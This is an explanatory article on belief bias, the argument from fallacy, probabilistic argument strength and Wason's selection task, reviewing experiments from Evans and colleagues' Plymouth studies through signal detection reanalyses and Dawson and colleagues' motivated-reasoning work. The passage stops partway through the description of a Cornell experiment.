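# Judging arguments by their conclusions: belief bias, Wason's selection task and the argument from fallacy

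## What does it mean to judge an argument by its conclusion?

An argument offers some statements, the premises, in support of another statement, the conclusion. Whether the conclusion is true and whether the premises support it are separate questions. People who judge an argument by its conclusion use their belief about whether the conclusion is true to decide whether the premises support it. If they think the conclusion is false, they say there is an error in the reasoning, often without having found one. If they think it is true, they accept the reasoning without checking it. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias. It is one of the oldest findings about human reasoning. Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, trace it to work published in 1929 and 1944.

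The reverse mistake is to infer that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is flawed. Logicians call this the argument from fallacy.

### Valid and sound arguments

Two short syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) are enough to see why truth and good reasoning come apart. The first is about roses:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore, roses are flowers.

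The second is about cigarettes:

- Everything made from plants is healthy.
- Cigarettes are made from plants.
- Therefore, cigarettes are healthy.

The first argument is invalid and the second is valid, but readers may be tempted to accept the first and reject the second because roses are flowers and cigarettes are not healthy.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* puts this in terms of form, saying that a valid argument has a form that rules out true premises with a false conclusion. The cigarette argument is valid because if everything made from plants were healthy, and cigarettes were made from plants, then cigarettes would have to be healthy. The rose argument is invalid. Its premises are that all flowers need water and that roses need water, but these don't rule out other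 things needing water too. If we replace "roses" with "dogs", both premises remain true, but the conclusion becomes that dogs are flowers. This shows that the argument's form is invalid, even though roses are in fact flowers.

Swapping words also works in the other direction. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) point out in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* that replacing "cigarettes" with "salads" makes the valid argument's conclusion plausible without changing whether it follows from the premises.

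The rose argument is hard to fault partly because the reader already knows that roses are flowers. A reader who adds that knowledge to the premises ends up with a valid but useless argument, since its conclusion is now among its premises. Similarly, people in ordinary speech often leave out premises they take to be obvious. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" does not have a valid form as it stands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some logicians would say it contains an unstated premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. With that premise added, the argument is valid. So when somebody calls an everyday argument invalid, the disagreement is often over whether an unstated premise is true, or whether the speaker was relying on it at all.

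A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so its conclusion must also be true. The cigarette argument is valid but unsound because its first premise is false. UnHerd (2019) gives deadly nightshade as an example of a plant product that does nobody any good. Both UnHerd and Gampa and colleagues use "sound" to mean what logicians call "valid".

Validity and believability can combine in four ways, and psychologists who study belief bias usually build their material from all four. Macchi and colleagues reproduce a set from earlier work by Ball and Stupple, with the roses in one corner:

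| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have wings; all crows are birds; so all crows have wings | All mammals can walk; all whales are mammals; so all whales can walk |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water; all roses need water; so all roses are flowers | All meat products can be eaten; all apples can be eaten; so all apples are meat products |

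Someone who ignored the logic and judged only by the conclusion would still be right about the crows and the apples. Only a person's answers about the whales and the roses show whether they are following the reasoning or checking the conclusion against what they know.

### Two errors in opposite directions

The first error is an inference from "the conclusion is wrong" to "the reasoning is flawed". The cigarette argument is a counterexample to it: the conclusion is wrong and the reasoning is fine. (Belief bias also covers the more comfortable version, from "the conclusion is right" to "the reasoning is good", and there the roses are the counterexample.)

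The second error is to infer that a conclusion is wrong because the reasoning for it is flawed. The argument about roses is a counterexample here too, since it is invalid but roses are flowers. Most true claims have had bad arguments made for them at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems to be better than it really is. Exposing a fallacy removes some support that the conclusion had appeared to have, but leaves any other support in place.

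The two errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose a reader doubts a claim and, for that reason alone, decides that an argument for it must contain a mistake. The reader then cites the mistake as a reason to doubt the claim. The doubt has grown without any new information. I expect this is hard to notice in oneself, because deciding that an argument is flawed feels like discovering something about it.

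### What a false conclusion does show

The first error resembles a correct inference, which is probably part of why it is tempting. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, then at least one of its premises is false, because a valid argument with true premises must, by definition, have a true conclusion.

The inference does not identify which premise is false. In one example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, she does not own a Honda, and therefore she owns a Saturn. If a neighbour knows that Elizabeth has no Saturn, at least one premise must be false, but it could be the first (she drives a Toyota) or the second (she does own a Honda). The neighbour would have to check. The false premise in the cigarette example is easy to spot only because everyone already knows about poisonous plants. A critic of an argument with six premises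 about an unfamiliar subject has no such knowledge to rely on, and may be able to conclude only that at least one premise is false.

The false conclusion also doesn't show that the argument is invalid. Elizabeth doesn't have a Saturn, but that doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A critic who says "the logic is wrong" when the problem is a false premise will probably look for the error in the wrong place.

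A false conclusion proves an argument invalid only when the critic independently knows that every premise is true. All basketballs are round and the Earth is round, but the Earth is not a basketball, so any argument from those premises to the conclusion that the Earth is a basketball must have an invalid form. The dogs example showed in the same way that the roses argument was invalid. People who dislike an argument's conclusion have often established only that it is false, not that the premises are true.

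We can infer even less about an argument's premises from a true conclusion. The argument "All fish are mammals; all whales are fish; so all whales are mammals" is valid and has a true conclusion, but both of its premises are false.

The same logic limits how confident a person can consistently be in uncertain beliefs. The probability that all the premises of a valid argument are true cannot be higher than the probability of its conclusion. A reader who sees that an argument is valid, but gives its conclusion a 5% chance, has to give the premises at most a 5% chance of all being true. If the reader had rated the premises higher than that, they can lower that estimate or raise the one for the conclusion. Logic does not settle which to change, and the choice depends on how good the reasons were for each belief.

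### Argument strength, priors and likelihood ratios

Most arguments outside logic and mathematics are not meant to be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes two large classes of such arguments: inductive arguments, which go from observed cases to unobserved ones (the sun has always risen in the east, so it will tomorrow), and abductive arguments, which go from some facts to the best explanation of them, as a prosecutor does in a closing speech. In both, the premises could be true and the conclusion false, so calling them invalid is accurate but a weak criticism.

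Such arguments have strength, which comes in degrees. An argument's strength is how much accepting its premises raises the probability of its conclusion. Sanson's *Argument Analysis* places validity at the top of the scale, which fits, because accepting the premises of a valid argument makes the conclusion certain. The encyclopedia's entry suggests a slightly different measure for inductive arguments: the share of possible situations where the premises hold in which the conclusion also holds. The difference matters for conclusions that were likely anyway. "This coin landed heads, so the sun will rise tomorrow" scores almost perfectly on the second measure, although the coin landing heads doesn't make the sunrise any more likely. On the first measure its strength is zero, which seems right.

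Strength by increase depends on where the reader starts. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the argument at hand. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To combine them it is easiest to write the prior as odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, and then multiply:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

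Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that a café near her office has gone out of business. Walking past at noon on a weekday, she sees that its lights are off. She would expect dark windows 90% of the time if the café had gone out of business, and perhaps 15% of the time if it hadn't, since cafés sometimes close for a day. The likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6, so her odds that it has gone out of business rise from 1:9 to 6:9, and her probability rises from 10% to 40%.

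Ana's argument ("if it had closed down, the lights would be off; the lights are off; so it has closed down") is deductively invalid, for much the same reason as the argument about roses. It is still fairly strong, because it makes its conclusion four times as probable as before, although the conclusion is still more likely false than true.

Her colleague Ben had heard that the owner wanted to retire, and his prior that the café had gone out of business was 50%. He sees the same windows, agrees with Ana about the ratio of 6, and ends up at about 86%. Ana thinks the café is probably still in business and Ben thinks it probably isn't, though neither has misjudged the evidence. So if two people disagree over a conclusion after seeing the same argument, that is weak grounds for accusing either of bias.

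Bias would look different. Suppose that Ana, because she is fairly confident the café is still trading, decides that dark windows at noon are hardly surprising in a working café, and shaves the ratio from 6 to 1.5. She has learned nothing about cafés or their lighting. Her probability now rises only to about 14%, because she has used her prior twice, once as the prior and once to discount the evidence. This is the first error restated in terms of probability. (A low prior can sometimes be a fair reason to distrust the evidence itself, for instance when it comes from a witness who is often wrong, so not every discount of this kind is a mistake.)

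The second error has a counterpart too. Suppose Ana learns that a power cut had darkened the whole street. Dark windows were then equally probable whether or not the café had gone out of business, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The argument is worthless, and her probability returns to the 10% she started with. If she dropped to 2% because the argument for closure failed, she would be committing the argument from fallacy.

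### Implausible and unwelcome conclusions

So far "wrong" has meant "false, in the reader's opinion". People also resist conclusions because they would hate them to be true. A conclusion is implausible if the reader thinks it is probably false, and unwelcome if the reader wishes it were false, whatever its probability. A conclusion can be either or both, depending on the reader.

A reasonably well-informed smoker would find "Cigarettes are healthy" implausible but very welcome, and "Smoking is likely to shorten my life" plausible but unwelcome. She would find "The cigarette I just finished will kill me by Friday" implausible and unwelcome, and "My health will improve if I stop" plausible and welcome.

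The distinction matters because the calculation above should include how believable a conclusion is, but not whether anyone wants it to be true. Ana was right to use her confidence that the café was still trading as her prior, but if she also loved the coffee there, that would be no evidence about whether it had closed. An unwelcome conclusion may be a good reason to check an argument twice, since acting on it will involve some loss, but it is no reason to expect the second check to find a flaw. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Belief bias, strictly, requires only that the reader find the conclusion believable or unbelievable.

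Disbelieving a conclusion and disliking it are hard to tell apart in practice, especially in politics. Gampa and colleagues define belief bias by how believable a conclusion is, but they also describe partisans as too lenient towards arguments whose conclusions are politically "palatable". One contested claim they mention is that tax increases harm the economy. A liberal who rejects a valid argument for that claim may think the claim is false, may not want it to be true, or quite likely both. The rejection looks the same in either case. A similar problem can arise with the psychologist Peter Wason's four-card problem, a puzzle about testing if-then rules, when people both doubt and dislike the rule. To separate the effects of belief and desire, a researcher needs mixed cases like the smoker's, where people believe a conclusion but wish it were false, or disbelieve it but wish it were true.

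## Do people call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion?

Psychologists have mostly studied belief bias with conclusions that few people care about, such as whether every police dog is highly trained. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that this sets the work apart from research on motivated reasoning, because the beliefs have no particular importance to the people who hold them. Someone who rejects a valid syllogism about police dogs probably disbelieves its conclusion but is unlikely to care whether it is true.

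People reject valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, and they accept invalid ones with believable conclusions even more often. Psychologists agree on this but disagree about whether belief changes how well people reason or only makes them more willing to answer "valid".

### The Plymouth experiments

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) set the design for most later studies. Evans and his colleagues distrusted much of the older evidence because some researchers had reported weak effects without testing whether chance could explain them, and others had asked the same people, in the same session, how believable a conclusion was and whether it followed. Revlin and colleagues had also pointed out that someone who misreads a premise and then reasons correctly from it can look biased. People often read "All A are B" as also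 meaning "All B are A", but this depends on the subject matter. They don't take "All dogs are animals" to mean that all animals are dogs. When Revlin's group controlled for such misreadings, they still found belief bias but considered it weak.

Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises beginning with "no" or "some", which keep their meaning when reversed. If no cigarettes are cheap, then no cheap things are cigarettes. Their four kinds of problem looked like this:

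| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive |

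The table combines two pairs of premises with two conclusions, and an argument's validity depends on which pair goes with which conclusion. In the valid argument on the right, some cigarettes are cheap and nothing addictive is cheap, so those cigarettes can't be addictive. The invalid argument on the left has the same premises, but they leave open whether anything besides cigarettes is addictive. Both conclusions have the form "some … are not …", so nobody could favour one because its wording sounded more like the premises.

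In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged four problems, one of each kind and each on a different topic. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words that read like news items. Evans and colleagues told the students to assume that everything in each passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

The second experiment, with 64 students, tested whether the set-up had caused the result. One group saw the premises without the passage, one thought aloud, one explained each answer afterwards, and one did not have to describe their reasoning. The researchers also varied the order of the terms in the conclusions, since people may prefer one order whatever the logic.

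In the earlier problems, students could have told valid arguments from invalid ones by matching words, because "some" went with the same term in the premises and the conclusion only when the argument was valid. For the third experiment, with 32 students, Evans and colleagues added premises that removed this cue. They also stressed in the instructions that "yes" meant the conclusion followed from the passage alone.

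These are the percentages of conclusions that students accepted:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions exactly as often as valid ones. They rejected more than half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The effects in the later experiments were smaller but still large. Removing the word-matching cue made almost no difference, and neither did the order of the terms. The four groups in the second experiment did not differ significantly, but with 16 students in each group, only a large difference could have been detected.

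Logic also influenced the students, who accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall in every experiment. But belief mattered more when the argument was invalid. In the second experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance of valid arguments by 24 percentage points and of invalid arguments by 53. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the size of one effect depends on the other factor. The interaction appeared in all three experiments, though in the third it fell just short of statistical significance. Most theories of belief bias are attempts to explain it.

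### What people said while they reasoned

Evans and colleagues recorded what students said and noted whether they mentioned the premises. For the 48 who thought aloud, they also noted the order in which things came up. On about 40% of problems, a student mentioned only the conclusion. On 29% the student started with the conclusion and then turned to the premises, and on 26% the student worked from the premises to the conclusion. The order went with large differences in how often students followed their beliefs against the logic:

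| What the student mentioned | Rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | Accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 70% | 73% |
| Conclusion, then premises | 48% | 78% |
| Premises, then conclusion | 30% | 54% |

Working from the premises helped, but students who did so still accepted more than half of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

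It is hard to know how much these remarks reveal the students' reasoning and how much they are excuses for answers already chosen. Evans and colleagues thought they were a mixture. Across the three experiments, 63% of the students who rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion brought up irrelevant information, compared with 26% of those who accepted it. When the conclusion was believable, students who accepted it brought up irrelevant information more often if it did not follow (60%) than if it did (47%). This suggests that some of the students who accepted an invalid argument sensed a problem with the logic and looked for other support.

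The difference does not seem to be between logical and illogical people. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 also accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. A student's answer to one problem was therefore almost no help in predicting their answer to the other.

The remarks also don't prove that starting with the conclusion causes belief bias. People who find a problem hard might turn to the conclusion for help. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports an experiment meant to steer people's attention directly by showing them the conclusion before the premises. This order made their reasoning worse but did not change the influence of belief.

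One objection to the design is that a valid argument with a false conclusion also has a false premise. Students who rejected the valid argument about cigarettes may have disbelieved the premise "no addictive things are cheap" rather than the conclusion. The instructions told them to assume the premises, but people don't always manage to do so. Evans and colleagues replied that on most of these problems students began with the conclusion, and that those who began with the premises accepted the argument 70% of the time. Disbelief in the premises is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the rejections, though it may explain some of them.

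### Why belief matters more when an argument is invalid

Evans and colleagues' first suggestion was selective scrutiny. On this account, people look at the conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept the argument without checking, and if they don't, they examine the logic. The first experiment fits this account, since validity made no difference when students believed the conclusion. The other two fit it less well, because students accepted more valid than invalid arguments with believable conclusions (86% against 66% in the second experiment, and 91% against 67% in the third), so they must have checked some of them. If disbelief prompted people to check, they should also have turned from the conclusion to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so on 31% of those problems and 27% of the others, a difference far too small to explain the interaction.

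Another suggestion was that people misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means. The conclusion of an invalid argument may be possible given its premises, or it may be impossible. If no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, it is possible that some cigarettes are not addictive, but impossible that all addictive things are cigarettes. In the 1983 experiments, the conclusion of every invalid argument was possible given its premises. According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people see that such a conclusion is possible, don't realise that this doesn't make the argument valid, and judge the argument by whether they believe the conclusion.

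The two accounts differ over invalid arguments whose premises rule out the conclusion. If people don't check conclusions they believe, they should accept these too, and the interaction should remain. If they go wrong only when a conclusion is left open, it should disappear. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) ran this test in the first two experiments of *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, and the interaction disappeared. This is strong evidence against selective scrutiny. (Evans and colleagues had also offered a duller explanation, that their believable conclusions were very believable and their unbelievable ones only mildly unbelievable. That alone would not explain why the interaction should depend on the kind of invalid argument.)

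However, mental model theory can explain the same result. On this theory, people judge an argument by imagining a situation in which the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion is true there. To be sure the argument is valid, they would have to look for other situations in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The premises "no addictive things are cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap" don't imply the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes". A reader may picture some cheap, non-addictive cigarettes and an expensive, addictive drug. The conclusion is true in this picture and the reader already believes it, so they stop there. If they kept looking, they might keep the cheap cigarettes but imagine that the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. Both premises would then be true and the conclusion false. People are more likely to keep looking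 for such a counterexample when the conclusion is unbelievable. If the premises rule out the conclusion, it is already false in the first picture, so looking further makes no difference.

Newstead and colleagues compared two explanations, mental models and misinterpreted necessity, in three further experiments and found strong support for mental models. They concluded that people stop at the first model they build if it agrees with a conclusion they believe. Counterexamples may also be easier to find for unbelievable conclusions. To see that "some cigarettes are not addictive" doesn't follow from its premises, readers need only imagine that every cigarette is addictive, which they probably believe already.

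Neither account easily explains why belief affects valid arguments. A valid argument has no counterexamples, so people can't find one by searching longer. Its conclusion is also necessary, so people should have no uncertainty to settle by relying on belief. Yet in the 1983 experiments, people accepted valid arguments 24 to 46 percentage points more often when the conclusions were believable. They could be making mistakes in their search, or they could be giving some weight to belief before they reason.

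Dual-process theories take up the second possibility by distinguishing quick, automatic responses, which draw on belief, from slower, deliberate reasoning. In Evans's later version, called selective processing, people are initially inclined to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones. If they then reason, they build a single model, looking for one that supports a believable conclusion or refutes an unbelievable one. Both kinds of model exist when the premises leave the conclusion open, but only the supporting kind exists for a valid argument, so belief has less influence there. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people under time pressure relied more on belief and less on logic, as one would expect from this account.

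Dual-process theorists disagree about whether belief comes first, reasoning comes first, or both start together. Stupple and Ball (2008) tried to find out in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning* by timing how long people looked at each part of a problem. Forty-eight undergraduates judged 16 syllogisms on a computer that kept the premises and conclusion covered. A student had to click on a statement to see it, and it disappeared when the mouse moved away.

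If selective scrutiny were right, students should have spent longer on the premises when the conclusion was unbelievable, but Stupple and Ball found no such difference. Students did spend longer on invalid arguments, as they should have if people reason first and fall back on belief when unsure. They also slowed down when belief and reasoning gave different answers, as with a valid argument for something unbelievable. Stupple and Ball took this as the best evidence for the parallel account, in which belief and reasoning run side by side.

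The evidence is not decisive. The slowdown was clear for valid arguments, but the corresponding difference for invalid ones was not statistically reliable. The parallel account also needs an extra assumption to explain why invalid arguments took longer overall. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) did find longer response times on conflict problems among 157 people.

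Stupple and Ball also made half their problems harder by rearranging the terms in the premises. Students accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones by about 20 percentage points on the easier problems and about 32 on the harder ones. The larger gap on harder problems is further evidence against selective scrutiny. If people merely tried and failed to check unbelievable conclusions, harder problems should have produced more random errors but no greater reliance on belief.

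### Worse reasoning or a lower standard?

In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that the effect these theories were trying to explain might not exist. Nearly all of the theories try to explain why people are better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable. The evidence for this was a difference between acceptance rates. In the second Plymouth experiment, students' acceptance rate was 49 percentage points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 20 points higher when it was believable. Dube and colleagues did not dispute those figures, but they denied that such a difference measures how well someone reasons.

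Their alternative was signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception and memory. In this model, each argument gives the reader an impression of how well the conclusion follows. Valid arguments give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some invalid arguments look better than some valid ones. The reader sets a threshold and says "valid" whenever the impression is above it. The hit rate is the share of valid arguments the reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of invalid ones.

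A reader can accept more arguments by lowering the threshold, without becoming any better or worse at reasoning. Suppose that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Moving only the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | False alarms | Hits | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16% | 50% | 34 points |
| Moderate | 31% | 69% | 38 points |
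| Lenient | 69% | 93% | 24 points |
| Very lenient | 84% | 98% | 14 points |

Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Points on the same curve represent the same ability with different thresholds, and a higher curve represents greater ability. The curve in this example is bent, so the last column rises and then falls as the reader grows more lenient. If believable conclusions led people to lower their threshold, subtracting false alarms from hits could make it look as though belief had harmed their reasoning.

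*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives acceptance rates from one of the 2010 experiments. When the conclusion was believable, people accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 68% and 32%. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones, so by this measure people reasoned much better about unbelievable conclusions.

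A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") estimates the distance between the two bell curves instead. Each rate is first converted into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

For believable conclusions this gives 1.08 − 0.28 = 0.80, and for unbelievable ones 0.47 − (−0.47) = 0.94. The gap is now much smaller in proportion, and nearly all of it could arise even if people had the same ability with both kinds of conclusion. If d′ is 0.87 for every argument and only the threshold moves, people should accept 87% of valid and 60% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 67% and 33% of those with unbelievable ones. Each figure is within one percentage point of the observed rate.

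Dube and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer on a six-point scale, from very sure the argument was invalid to very sure it was valid. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives a strict threshold, and including less confident answers gives more lenient ones, so the ratings produce a whole curve instead of two points. The curve bent as signal detection theory predicts, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay along the same curve.

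A lower threshold still leads to mistakes. With the acceptance rates above, people wrongly rejected 14% of valid arguments when they believed the conclusion and 32% when they didn't. They wrongly accepted 61% of invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion and 32% when they didn't. Someone who applies a stricter standard to conclusions they disbelieve will reject more of the bad arguments for them, but also more of the good ones.

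Rotello and Heit show that a common way of reporting belief bias can't settle the dispute. Researchers often compare accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree with accuracy where they conflict (77% and 54% in the example above). But if people say "valid" more often to believable conclusions, they will always score better when logic and belief agree, however well they reason. The same pattern can appear when belief has no role. In another of the 2010 experiments, all the problems were abstract and half were valid, but the researchers told one group that 85% were valid and another that 15% were. Treating the problems as "believable" for the group that said "valid" more often, and as "unbelievable" for the other, gives accuracies of 74% and 44%. So lower accuracy on conflict problems, which Robison and Unsworth also found, is mostly another measure of how much people favour believable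 conclusions, though the longer response times are separate evidence.

### Replies and the meta-analysis

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011. Klauer had earlier proposed, with Musch and Naumer, that people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess. Belief could affect both detection and guessing. The ROC can be a straight line under this kind of model. Klauer and Kellen argued that it is straight when people only answer "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most studies. They also argued that the bend in the 2010 data did not rule out such a model. Confidence ratings may bend the curve because of how people use the scale. The dispute matters because subtraction is a fair measure if the line is straight and rises at 45 degrees. Dube and colleagues defended their conclusion in a further reply.

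Another worry was that Dube and colleagues had combined different people's answers. Trippas and colleagues illustrate the risk with two people of equal ability (d′ = 1). The strict one has 31% hits and 7% false alarms, while the lenient one has 84% and 50%. Averaging their rates gives a d′ of only 0.76. If people's thresholds varied more for one kind of conclusion than for the other, averaging could create a false difference in ability or hide a real one.

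Trippas and colleagues reanalysed individual answers from 993 people in 22 data sets, using a model that allowed for differences between people, syllogisms and studies. People's estimated ability to tell valid from invalid syllogisms was 0.67 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.62 for believable ones, with 95% intervals that almost completely overlapped. Given the data, a difference of practically zero was about seven times as probable as it had been before. On average, belief affected how often people said "valid" but had little or no effect on how well they told valid from invalid. Trippas and colleagues also found that the simple version of the model, with bell curves of equal width, fitted well enough for researchers to use it to reanalyse older studies that hadn't collected confidence ratings.

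This does not fully explain the Plymouth results. In the second experiment, d′ calculated from the acceptance rates is 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. In the third, it is 0.90 and 1.63. These figures are rough, since they combine people's answers and rest on only 64 judgments of each kind, but they suggest that a shifting threshold was not the only cause. Trippas and colleagues suggest that people may approach syllogisms differently when they expect a long series. The studies with confidence ratings usually gave each person between 16 and 64 syllogisms, while the Plymouth students judged only four or eight.

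Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In one of the studies, people who solved at least one of three trick questions had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, while those who solved none had 0.49 and 0.55. The more reflective people behaved roughly as mental model theorists would expect, but this comparison comes from a single study.

The average result can also be described in more than one way. People may lower their threshold for calling an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, or they may keep the same threshold while belief makes every such argument, valid or invalid, seem stronger. Trippas and colleagues point out that the standard model can't be used to tell these apart, because both produce the same hits and false alarms. In the second case, readers wouldn't be knowingly going easy on arguments with believable conclusions.

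In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) tested whether people set a more lenient threshold for calling an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. A conference version, *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, describes two experiments in which people judged syllogisms and rated their confidence. In the first, each person saw both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the second, each person saw only one kind, so nobody had to change their threshold from one problem to the next. Belief had much the same effect in both experiments, and Stephens and colleagues concluded that people do set a more lenient threshold for conclusions they believe.

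## What does Wason's selection task show about claims people want to be false?

Unlike syllogisms about police dogs, Wason's selection task can show whether people reason differently about conclusions they dislike, because a researcher can build it around a rule that people would hate to be true. People doing the task choose which evidence to look at to find out whether a rule holds, rather than judging somebody else's argument. In two American experiments, people who wanted a rule to be false chose better evidence than people who didn't mind the rule.

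### The four cards

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card's letter is a vowel, its number is even. People must pick only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The right answer is E and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the only cards worth turning are those that could turn out to have that pair:

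- **E** could have an odd number on the back, which would break the rule.
- **K** is not a vowel, so any number on the back is compatible with the rule.
- **4** can't break the rule. A vowel on the back would fit it, and so would a consonant, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.
- **7** could have a vowel on the back, which would break the rule.

Psychologists write such rules as "if p then q". Here p is "has a vowel" and q is "has an even number", so the right cards are the E (p) and the 7 (not-q). Choosing the 4 would make sense if the rule also meant that every even number has a vowel behind it, and some people probably read it that way.

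### What people choose

In the earliest experiments, 46% of people chose p and q, 33% chose p alone, and only 4% chose p and not-q. Later results were less extreme. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and sorted them by the kind of rule. Abstract rules were about things like letters and numbers, while everyday rules had familiar content, such as where someone travels and by what transport. Deontic rules state what people may or must do, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. These are the percentages for the four most common answers:

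| Kind of rule | p | p and q | p, q and not-q | p and not-q (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (104 experiments) | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday (44 experiments) | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Deontic (80 experiments) | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

Each row adds up to about 100, so the percentages appear to leave out everyone who gave some other answer. Leaving those people out can change the percentages a lot. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues describe, 39% of the 351 participants gave another answer and only 20 (6%) chose the right two cards.

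The deontic version is much easier, but it is also a different task. Someone checking ages in a bar takes the rule for granted and looks for people breaking it, whereas people given abstract or everyday rules have to find out whether the rule is true.

Wason blamed people's errors on confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that would support a claim rather than evidence that would refute it. Paying people for correct answers didn't help much, so lack of effort isn't the whole explanation. But *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports that people who made repeated choices and received feedback learned to look for counterexamples to the rule instead of examples of it.

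Ragni and colleagues think people start with the cards that the rule mentions and look for counterexamples only if they think further. They argued that their data eliminated nearly all of the 15 or so rival theories. David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer disagreed, objecting in their abstract (reprinted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask*, 2020) that the favoured model often fails to fit the data. The dispute is about why people choose as they do. Hardly anyone doubts that most people overlook the not-q card when the rule is abstract.

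### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, predicted that people would remember to turn over the not-q card if they wanted the rule to be false. They based this on a distinction Thomas Gilovich had drawn in 1991. When people like a claim, they ask themselves "Can I believe this?", and some supporting evidence is enough. When they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?", and any weakness in the evidence is a reason to say no. Almost every claim has some evidence in its favour and almost all evidence has some weakness, so people can often reach the answer they want while feeling they have been fair.

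Either standard can be reasonable. A criminal court requires more proof than a civil court, so the same evidence can be sufficient in a civil case but not in a criminal one. Choosing a standard becomes a problem when people base the choice on the answer they want.

An earlier study by C. George (1991) seemed to show the effect that Dawson and colleagues were looking for. People imagined buying a car and tested either the rule that buyers of a certain make are always satisfied or the rule that they are always dissatisfied. In one comparison, 64% chose the not-q card for the unpleasant rule and 27% for the pleasant one. But the not-q card for the unpleasant rule was "satisfied buyer", and people chose that card more often whichever rule they were testing. They may have preferred to look at a happy customer. The car was also imaginary, so people had little reason to care whether the rule was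 true.

### Early death and ugly stereotypes

Dawson and colleagues gave everyone in their first experiment the same four cards and varied which students the rule threatened. Forty-four students at Cornell University answered 24 questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were. Nearly everyone answers such questions with mostly low numbers or mostly high ones, so each student could easily tell whether they were "low" or "high" in what the experimenter called emotional lability.

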